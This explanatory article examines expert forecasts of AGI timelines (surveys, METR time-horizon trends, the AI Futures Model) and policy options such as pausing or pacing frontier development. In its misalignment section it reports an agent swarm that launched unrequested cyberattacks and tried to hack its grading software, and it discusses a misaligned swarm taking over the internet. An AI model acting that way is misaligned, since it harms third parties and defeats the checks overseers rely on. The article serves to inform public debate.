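# Do Expert Forecasts of AGI Timelines Tell Us Whether AI Research Should Continue Now?

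## What are AGI timelines, and what would it mean to stop AI research?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about whether any current system qualifies, and they disagree more about when one that clearly does will arrive. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when that will happen. Governments, investors and AI companies now plan around timelines. People also cite them in the public argument over AI research, some taking a distant date as a reason to continue and others taking a near one as a reason to slow down or stop.

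### The milestone changes the date

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the American research organisation RAND, but admit that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Other forecasters use different definitions, which can shift the predicted date of AGI by decades.

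In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) strictly, as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Read literally, that includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. They asked a separate group of respondents about full automation of labour, the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

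Nobody has explained the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, which is a large gap to attribute to that distinction. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to deployment, because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as laboratories to build them. The questionnaire does not support this explanation, since both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, or the wording may have led people to give different numbers.

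The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses a series of narrower milestones, most of them about AI research itself. The lowest is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful for coding that the top company in the field would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A higher milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Higher still is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's test for TED-AI is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources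 and three months to prepare.

None of these milestones needs a robot, and a Superhuman AI Researcher could be useless at law or accountancy, which is one reason the dates are so much earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Part of the gap between these forecasts and the survey's 2047 is real disagreement, since experts who share a definition and the same data still disagree widely. But the two groups were also forecasting different things, three years apart.

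AGI is worth forecasting even though the term is vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud from below and pack for it, even though they won't be able to say exactly which step took them into it.

Even when forecasters agree on a milestone, they may be dating different stages of it. Sarma and colleagues separate three. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, firms and the public use it in ordinary products and work. Later still, it begins to affect productivity, jobs or the balance of power between countries. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The gaps between stages may be long, as they were for American factories, which took two to four decades to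 turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains. They may also be short, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

For policy, the stage matters as much as the year. A system that can break into other people's computers is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if no one has released it, while a retraining scheme for workers can wait for signs in the labour market. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says a timeline might instead measure the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. None of the three stages captures that point, which could come well before any effect appears in economic statistics.

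### A timeline is a probability for each year

A careful forecaster's AGI timeline gives some chance that AGI arrives next year, some chance that it arrives the year after, and so on for decades. Newspapers report timelines as single years. The year people quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

The spread is normally lopsided, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time. Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who in early 2026 had a forecast for AI at the level of top experts. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the range holding 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that anyone told "four years" would hear something like "between three and five". Kokotajlo's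 dates have since moved earlier, with the November update. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years.

Two invented forecasters show what the median leaves out.

| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 20% |
| 2032 | 15% | 38% |
| 2036 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 95% | 70% |

A headline would report both forecasts as "AGI in 2036", but the median doesn't show that B is less certain than A. B thinks arrival by the end of 2028 is ten times as likely as A does, and also thinks it far more likely that AGI still won't exist in 2050. The probability of arrival much sooner than the median is called the early tail of the forecast, and a government that needs two years to pass a law should care about it a good deal.

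Readers can easily miss that these forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 date on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Such dates are forecasts of what happens if no one intervenes, so they cannot show that intervening would be futile.

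### Recursive self-improvement and misalignment

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds up further progress. This is why forecasters care so much about automated coders and researchers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describing a spectrum. At the mundane end, companies have for years used AI models to write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human taking part or understanding the process. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon. It is uncertain how fast AI would then improve. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from matching the best researchers to superintelligence (AI much better than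 the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) within months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the aims an AI system acts on and the aims its developers meant it to have. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person asks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, launched unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the software that graded their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a later swarm that is just as badly aligned and much more capable. Self-improvement makes misalignment more dangerous, because a misaligned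 system that designs its own successors may pass on its faults while people are checking less of the work. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and they see its use for self-improvement as the central danger.

### What "continue" and "stop" can mean

At least six policies hide behind the choice between continuing AI research and stopping it.

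The loosest option is to continue as now, with companies training whatever they choose under existing rules. People who favor this may still take risk seriously. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on withstanding the shocks of advanced AI rather than trying to win the race to build it or restrict its pace. Sarma and colleagues also want investment in innovation to continue whatever one believes about timelines, with safety measures adjusted to what AI systems can actually do.

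Another option is to continue development on the condition that companies assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the firm. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation along these lines. It also includes limits on the speed of development, so it belongs partly under the next option.

That option is pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development (the training of the most capable general models) without halting it. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days in which companies may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. They do not ask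 for a slowdown or a pause now.

A pause would halt frontier development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Lifland wants one as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations on an international slowdown would follow. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause, until alignment and security are in a much better state. Amodei rejects pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

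A ban on superintelligence would forbid one product indefinitely but could allow most other AI work to continue. Toby Ord thinks such a ban and a treaty on superintelligence between the United States and China are both possible, according to the summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

The last option is to halt all AI research. This would stop a hospital's work on software that reads scans, as well as the safety research that most advocates of a pause want more time for. Almost no one proposes it, though loose wording can suggest otherwise. In a December post, Lifland refers to pausing "AI R&D", but in a November post, Lifland and colleagues specify frontier AI development as the target. Debates over whether AI research should continue are nearly always about whether a small number of companies should keep building more capable general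 models, and how fast.

### From a date to a decision

Two people can accept the same forecast and reach different decisions, as Sarma and colleagues observe, because they also bring values, constraints and a tolerance for risk. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. An argument that runs from a timeline to a policy needs four premises:

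1. A date: how likely the milestone is to arrive by a given time if nobody intervenes.
2. A risk: what could go wrong if it arrives then, and how probable that is.
3. A view of what delay achieves: whether people would use the extra time to reduce the risk, and whether rivals would use it to catch up.
4. A judgement of value: how much the harm avoided matters against the benefits postponed, and whose interests count.

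Lifland and Amodei both think the danger is close and that misalignment could be catastrophic. Lifland expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. They disagree about the third premise. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and fears that a full stop would let authoritarian states build the technology first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an agreement with China is necessary.

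## What do surveyed experts expect, and do they want research to continue?

Lifland and Amodei have thought about timelines far more than most AI researchers, but neither speaks for the field. Surveys come closer. The best-known ones give a 50% chance of something like AGI by dates ranging from the early 2030s to 2116. They seem to conflict just as much on policy. In one survey, published in 2025, 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full control is assured. In another, which the press covered in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Much of the variation in both timelines and policy views comes from whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

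### When surveyed researchers expect AGI

The 2047 estimate from Grace and colleagues is too old to show what experts believe now, though people still quote it that way. Respondents filled in the questionnaire in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The survey looks newer than it is because the journal version came out in October 2025.

Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 1,714 received the question about HLMI. Their pooled forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. A smaller survey in the summer of 2022, with nearly the same questions, had put the even chance at 2060. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so a shift to 13 years earlier in about fourteen months was surprising. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT and the models that followed it.

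The average forecast reaches 50% in 2047, which may not be the year any respondent would have given. Each person supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and can have a long tail on the right) and then averaged the curves. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive within ten years and another is certain that it will take more than a century. Their average stays at 50% for the ninety years in between, so the "median" could be almost any year in that period. The real answers were less extreme but still ranged widely. Grace and colleagues point out that the 2023 curve has a narrower confidence band than the 2022 curve only because more people answered, not because researchers had come to agree.

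The team asked for those three points in two ways. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, around 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, around 2057. The fixed-year wording also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the headline date of 2047. People with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to either version, so a gap this large suggests that many respondents had no such forecast before they opened the questionnaire.

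The 2116 date for full automation of labour raises the same suspicion. The team assigned questions at random, so the 774 people who answered this one are unlikely to have been much more sceptical than the others, and the difference probably comes from the questions themselves. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate may give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Also, only the HLMI group was told to assume undisrupted science, so the later date may include some allowance for wars and other interruptions.

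Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continues at the same pace, the median answer implies another 19 years to human-level performance. That is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly than to the 93 they gave for full automation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides much more recent timeline forecasts. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and members of the public, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

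For that wave the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of the job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

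This is an easier target than HLMI in most respects. It excludes physical work and allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost more than a person. Yet the median expert gave a date of 2050, three years later than the 2023 respondents gave for HLMI. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

The panel's answers imply an overall median date for AGI of roughly 2057, about seven years later than the 2050 median, which is conditional. The panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption and lowers the chance to about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional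 chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person.

The panellists were also predicting when a majority opinion would form, which could happen years after the system exists, or before it does if people are easily impressed. Because the definition requires a commercial product, it excludes any model that a company keeps for its own research, however capable.

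An earlier question had also asked the panel to predict its own future opinions, and the institute at first misreported the answers. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. A reader objected that the panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. Someone who thinks rapid progress very unlikely, but expects colleagues to argue about what counts, might still predict that 23% of them will choose it. The institute accepted the point and reworded its report. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because it concerns a single event, whether more than half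 of the panel will agree by 2100, and a person can sensibly put a probability on that.

The panel expects AI to keep improving, even though its dates for AGI are late. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. When the survey wave opened, the best figure was an hour and a half, and before it closed, METR had measured just over three hours. The typical expert on the panel therefore expects about twenty years to pass between AI that can do these eight-hour tasks and AI that the panel would call AGI. Forecasters who expect AGI in the next few years think this gap will be far shorter, and much of the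 disagreement between the two groups is about its length.

Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s come mostly from people who sought out the question. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise a forecast, the median date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 in 2023, so being a regular forecaster does not by itself lead to an early date. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Half of them gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

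| Who answered | When | What they were dating | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,714 AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 774 AI authors (same survey) | October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
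| LEAP superforecasters (same survey) | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | AGI, as the site defines it | 2031 |
| 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |

### Who gets asked, and who answers

There is no list of AGI experts to sample at random, so every organiser has to decide who counts. Grace and colleagues chose people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. That is a reasonable definition of an AI researcher, though they concede that such people are experts in AI and not in forecasting. LEAP can partly test whether this matters by putting the same questions to superforecasters, whose strength is forecasting rather than AI. The two groups' dates for AGI were three years apart, which is very little for a question like this.

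Nationality seems to matter more. In the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A later survey with more Asian-educated researchers could therefore produce an earlier date even if no one had changed their mind.

Some researchers declined to take part. One was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who was among the roughly 20,000 researchers the 2023 team invited. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and refused because too many of them took the viewpoint of people who already feared an AI catastrophe. On this view, asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that extinction is a real possibility.

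About 14% of those invited took part in the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance. But comparing groups cannot reveal whether people left because of what the questions assumed, unless those people share a career stage or a region. If many left for this reason, as Dietterich did, the survey overstates how worried the field is. The effect on the forecast dates is harder to guess, since a researcher can find talk of extinction silly and still expect very capable machines soon.

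The opposite complaint has been made about the sample of summit attendees. A reader of the survey wrote that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a cluster of beliefs, gave them memos by central figures in that cluster, and then polled them. The reader guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The 2033 date is good evidence of what that community believes, but it adds little independent support for an early date because the respondents had been reading one another's work.

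Researchers may not realise how much they disagree about when HLMI will arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Anyone who says that "most experts" expect AGI by some year may be relying on the same kind of impression, formed among colleagues who attend the same conferences.

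### What researchers say should be done

Fewer surveys have asked about policy, and the questions differ even more than the ones about dates.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents how fast AI should advance worldwide, over a five-year period, to leave them "most optimistic for humanity's future". The answers came out close to balanced:

| Preferred speed of AI progress | Share of respondents |
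|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Among respondents, 35% wanted slower progress and 39% wanted faster, but the survey gave no option to stop. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the most common objection to slowing down, that rivals would carry on. A researcher who would support a slowdown only if it applied to everyone could therefore honestly answer "somewhat slower" and then vote against every actual proposal because it would bind only the companies that obeyed it.

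The same researchers took the dangers seriously. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Some 58% put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more, yet about 65% of those who answered the question on speed preferred the current speed or a faster one. If that group was typical of all respondents, at least a fifth of respondents held both views.

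These views can be consistent. Most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and a respondent could also believe that delay would not reduce the risk. Seventy per cent said society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, which is a way to respond to the risk without changing the speed of AI development.

People arguing for continued AI research cite the AAAI survey most often. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, published the survey, which 475 people answered, in 2025 with a panel report on the future of the field. Two widely cited findings are that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI, and that 70% opposed halting AGI research until full control is assured.

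The respondents behind the first of these findings were judging a method and gave no date, though the finding is often read as a long timeline. A researcher can think that bigger versions of today's systems will fall short and still expect somebody to find what is missing within five years. The meaning of "current approach" also keeps changing, because the companies change their methods as well as the size of their models.

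The second finding concerns a severe proposal to halt research, not just the training of the largest models, until humans had full control, a condition that might never be met. Researchers could consistently oppose that halt and still accept a two-year pause or Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The 70% figure clearly shows that the proposed halt had little support among AI researchers at the time, but it doesn't show what they thought of milder ones.

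The most recent figure points the other way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. "Slowing or stopping" covers everything from a short delay before each release to an indefinite ban, so very few of them may want to stop. Limiting the proposal to frontier development also confines it to a handful of companies. Most academics could therefore support it without restricting their own work, whereas a halt to AGI research might affect some of them. Without details of who answered and which options they were given, the figure does not show that a majority of AI researchers favour a pause.

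A petition is weaker evidence of opinion than any of these surveys. Many well-placed employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the list of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

Questions about what worries researchers give different results again, depending on how open they are. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers, some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and others at universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had gone to them to discuss that very scenario, which probably helped. A team at University College London went to over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries and simply asked, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not what kept most of them up at night, according to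 Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

This is more consistent with the 2023 survey than it first appears. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still think first of deepfakes when answering an open-ended question. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79%. These concerns support rules on how people use AI and apply to existing systems, so they give little guidance on whether to build more capable ones.

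The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts in 2026 and found that most think AI governance is failing. Their chief concerns included job disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. An expert who holds all of these views could still want development to speed up, slow down or carry on as it is.

### Has opinion moved since 2025?

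The AAAI survey and the one that Sandle reports cannot establish that researchers opposed a halt in 2025 and came to support one by late 2026. A researcher could have sided with the majority both times without changing their views, by rejecting an indefinite halt to AGI research and favouring a slower pace at a few companies.

A closer comparison is with the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023. An increase to more than half would be a rise of at least 15 points. Some of that rise may well be real, given how much AI has improved. But the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, had no option to stop, and asked what would make people feel optimistic, not what policy they support. Each of these differences could move the result by several points. The gap between answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions shows how large such effects can be.

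The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question twice, which gives the best evidence of whether they changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its panellists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture is at 9, and level 10 is for events on the scale of the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute also asked the public, whose forecasts barely changed.

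Expectations rose, though less than someone following the news over those nine months might have guessed. Of all the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. These forecasts are about the size of AI's effects and don't show whether panellists want research to continue, since someone who moved from "electricity" to "agriculture" might want to slow down or to get the benefits sooner.

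The trend in forecast dates depends on which surveys one compares. Metaculus users' forecast moved eight years earlier between 2023 and 2025. The AI authors surveyed in 2023 gave a date of 2047, while the LEAP experts surveyed in 2026 gave 2050 for an easier milestone. The later date probably reflects different people answering a different question, rather than experts becoming more cautious. Comparing policy preferences across surveys requires at least as much care, because the organisers have not asked about the same policies.

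### Do people with shorter timelines want to slow down?

The public argument assumes that if a near AGI is a reason to slow down, the people who expect one soon will be the ones asking for a slowdown. A proper test would sort individual respondents by the date they gave and compare their answers on speed. Grace and colleagues collected data for such a test, since nearly all of their respondents gave a date for either HLMI or full automation, and some of the same people answered the question on speed. In their headline results, they report the dates and the answers on speed separately.

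Comparisons between groups offer indirect evidence, and only some of them support the assumption. The summit attendees fit it: they expect AGI by 2033, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 is 25%, far above the 5% that AI authors surveyed in 2023 gave for extremely bad outcomes. But people attend a summit on existential risk because they are worried about it, so this sample cannot show whether expecting AGI early made them worried.

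In the LEAP results the order is reversed. The three groups the institute questioned line up like this:

| Group | Median date for eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

Across the three groups, those that expect faster AI progress are also more optimistic about its effects. Optimists may still support slowing down, though, and the pattern may not hold for individuals within each group. It might hold because people who are impressed by AI will tend to expect faster progress and more benefit from it than people who think it overrated. That would offset any tendency for early dates to cause alarm, so a survey that asked only about dates and policy could find no relationship between them even if both effects were strong.

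Nearer dates for HLMI do not seem to have made researchers more anxious. Grace and colleagues used nearly the same questions in their 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the expected date came 13 years closer between them. Yet the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the share who wanted more priority for safety research barely changed, from 68% to 70%. That second share had climbed from 49% between 2016 and the summer of 2022, a period in which the expected date moved by only one year. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues rather than two, but respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain these results.

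In that period, researchers' wish for caution grew while their timelines did not change, then levelled off when their timelines shortened. Respondents in 2023 still expected AGI to be more than twenty years away, on average. Researchers may not see a change in forecast from 37 years to 24 as a reason to do anything differently, though they might if the forecast were two years. Few of those surveyed have ever given a forecast that short, so their answers are a poor guide to what the field would want if most researchers came to expect AGI before the end of the decade.

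## How do trend-based models reach dates only a few years away?

The best-known forecasts of AGI before 2030 extend a trend. Forecasters choose something measurable about AI, work out how fast it has been growing, and decide what level would count as AGI. They then use simple arithmetic to find when the trend will reach that level. Most also move the date earlier because AI now does part of the work of producing better AI.

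The first widely read models of this kind extrapolated the growth of computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets. The median was about 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040. The model's weak point was its estimate of the computation required. Comparisons with the brain can start from what one person learns in a lifetime or from all the evolution that produced people, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than ten billion. Progress in AI gave little evidence about which was right. Many forecasters have since switched to measures of what AI systems can do.

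### Extending the time horizon

The usual measure is METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. In March 2025 the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. Task length refers to the time a person takes, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a 12-hour task.

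Suppose the best model has a horizon of 2 hours, and a forecaster thinks AI will be able to take over programming at 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The calculation is:

months needed = log2(required horizon ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

The required horizon is 1,000 times the current one, so reaching it takes about 10 doublings. That is 40 months at one doubling every 4 months, or 55 months at one every 5.5 months.

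| Required horizon, starting from 2 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 40 months | 55 months | 70 months |
| 6,000 hours | 46 months | 64 months | 81 months |

Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the required level, a forecaster can be badly wrong about that level and still get a similar date. Tripling the level adds only about six months at the faster rate. A mistake about the doubling time changes the date much more, since it applies to every doubling.

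The real horizons are already well past 2 hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates for successive models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of its data, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. From 12 hours, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in the spring of 2028 at the recent rate and in mid-2030 at the original one.

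A 50% success rate is a low standard for a machine that is supposed to replace programmers. By May 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of three hours at 80% success. If that horizon grows as quickly as the 50% horizon has recently, the projected date becomes early 2029.

The longest tasks are also the least well measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Even with the larger set, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. At a 4-month doubling time, an error of that size moves the date by only about five months. The bigger worry is that a 2,000-hour task is far longer than any in the test, so the forecaster has to assume that the trend continues through difficulties nobody has measured.

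The trend may also bend upwards. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4 months, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. This rule is not believable if extended indefinitely, because it would fit an infinite number of doublings into 40 months, but even a small bend makes a large difference to the forecast. One reason to expect a bend is that a model with a very long horizon might need no new skill to handle a task twice as long. Another is that AI speeds up the research behind the trend. This second effect is easy to count twice, because the recent doubling time already includes any help that researchers get from AI now.

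### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model to handle this feedback. The model tracks effective compute, the computing power a developer would need to match a given system using the methods of a fixed earlier date. Effective compute grows as companies use more chips and researchers find better methods. In the simulations, AI does a growing share of the coding and gets better at research taste, which is judging which experiments are worth running. Both make effective compute grow faster, which produces better AI. The right parameter values are unknown, so each forecaster supplies ranges, and the program runs many simulations with values drawn from them. The simulations produce a spread of dates, which the forecasters then adjust for whatever they think the model leaves out.

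The group's forecast dates moved later when it released the model in December 2025. The older model behind its *AI 2027* scenario had put a slightly more demanding coding milestone at December 2028, and Lifland's own median for that milestone had been 2030. Under the new model, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032. The dates have moved earlier at every update since.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
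|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None given |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April changes can be roughly reproduced by hand. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's revised test and several new models all showed faster growth. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about how good a coder has to be, rather than an estimate from data. Together, the changes move the forecast from the 64-month cell to the 40-month cell in the table of horizons above, a difference of two years. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half.

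By August, Lifland and colleagues had lost some confidence in the method. They wrote that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the threshold for an Automated Coder. One relates the leading AI company's revenue to capabilities. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it.

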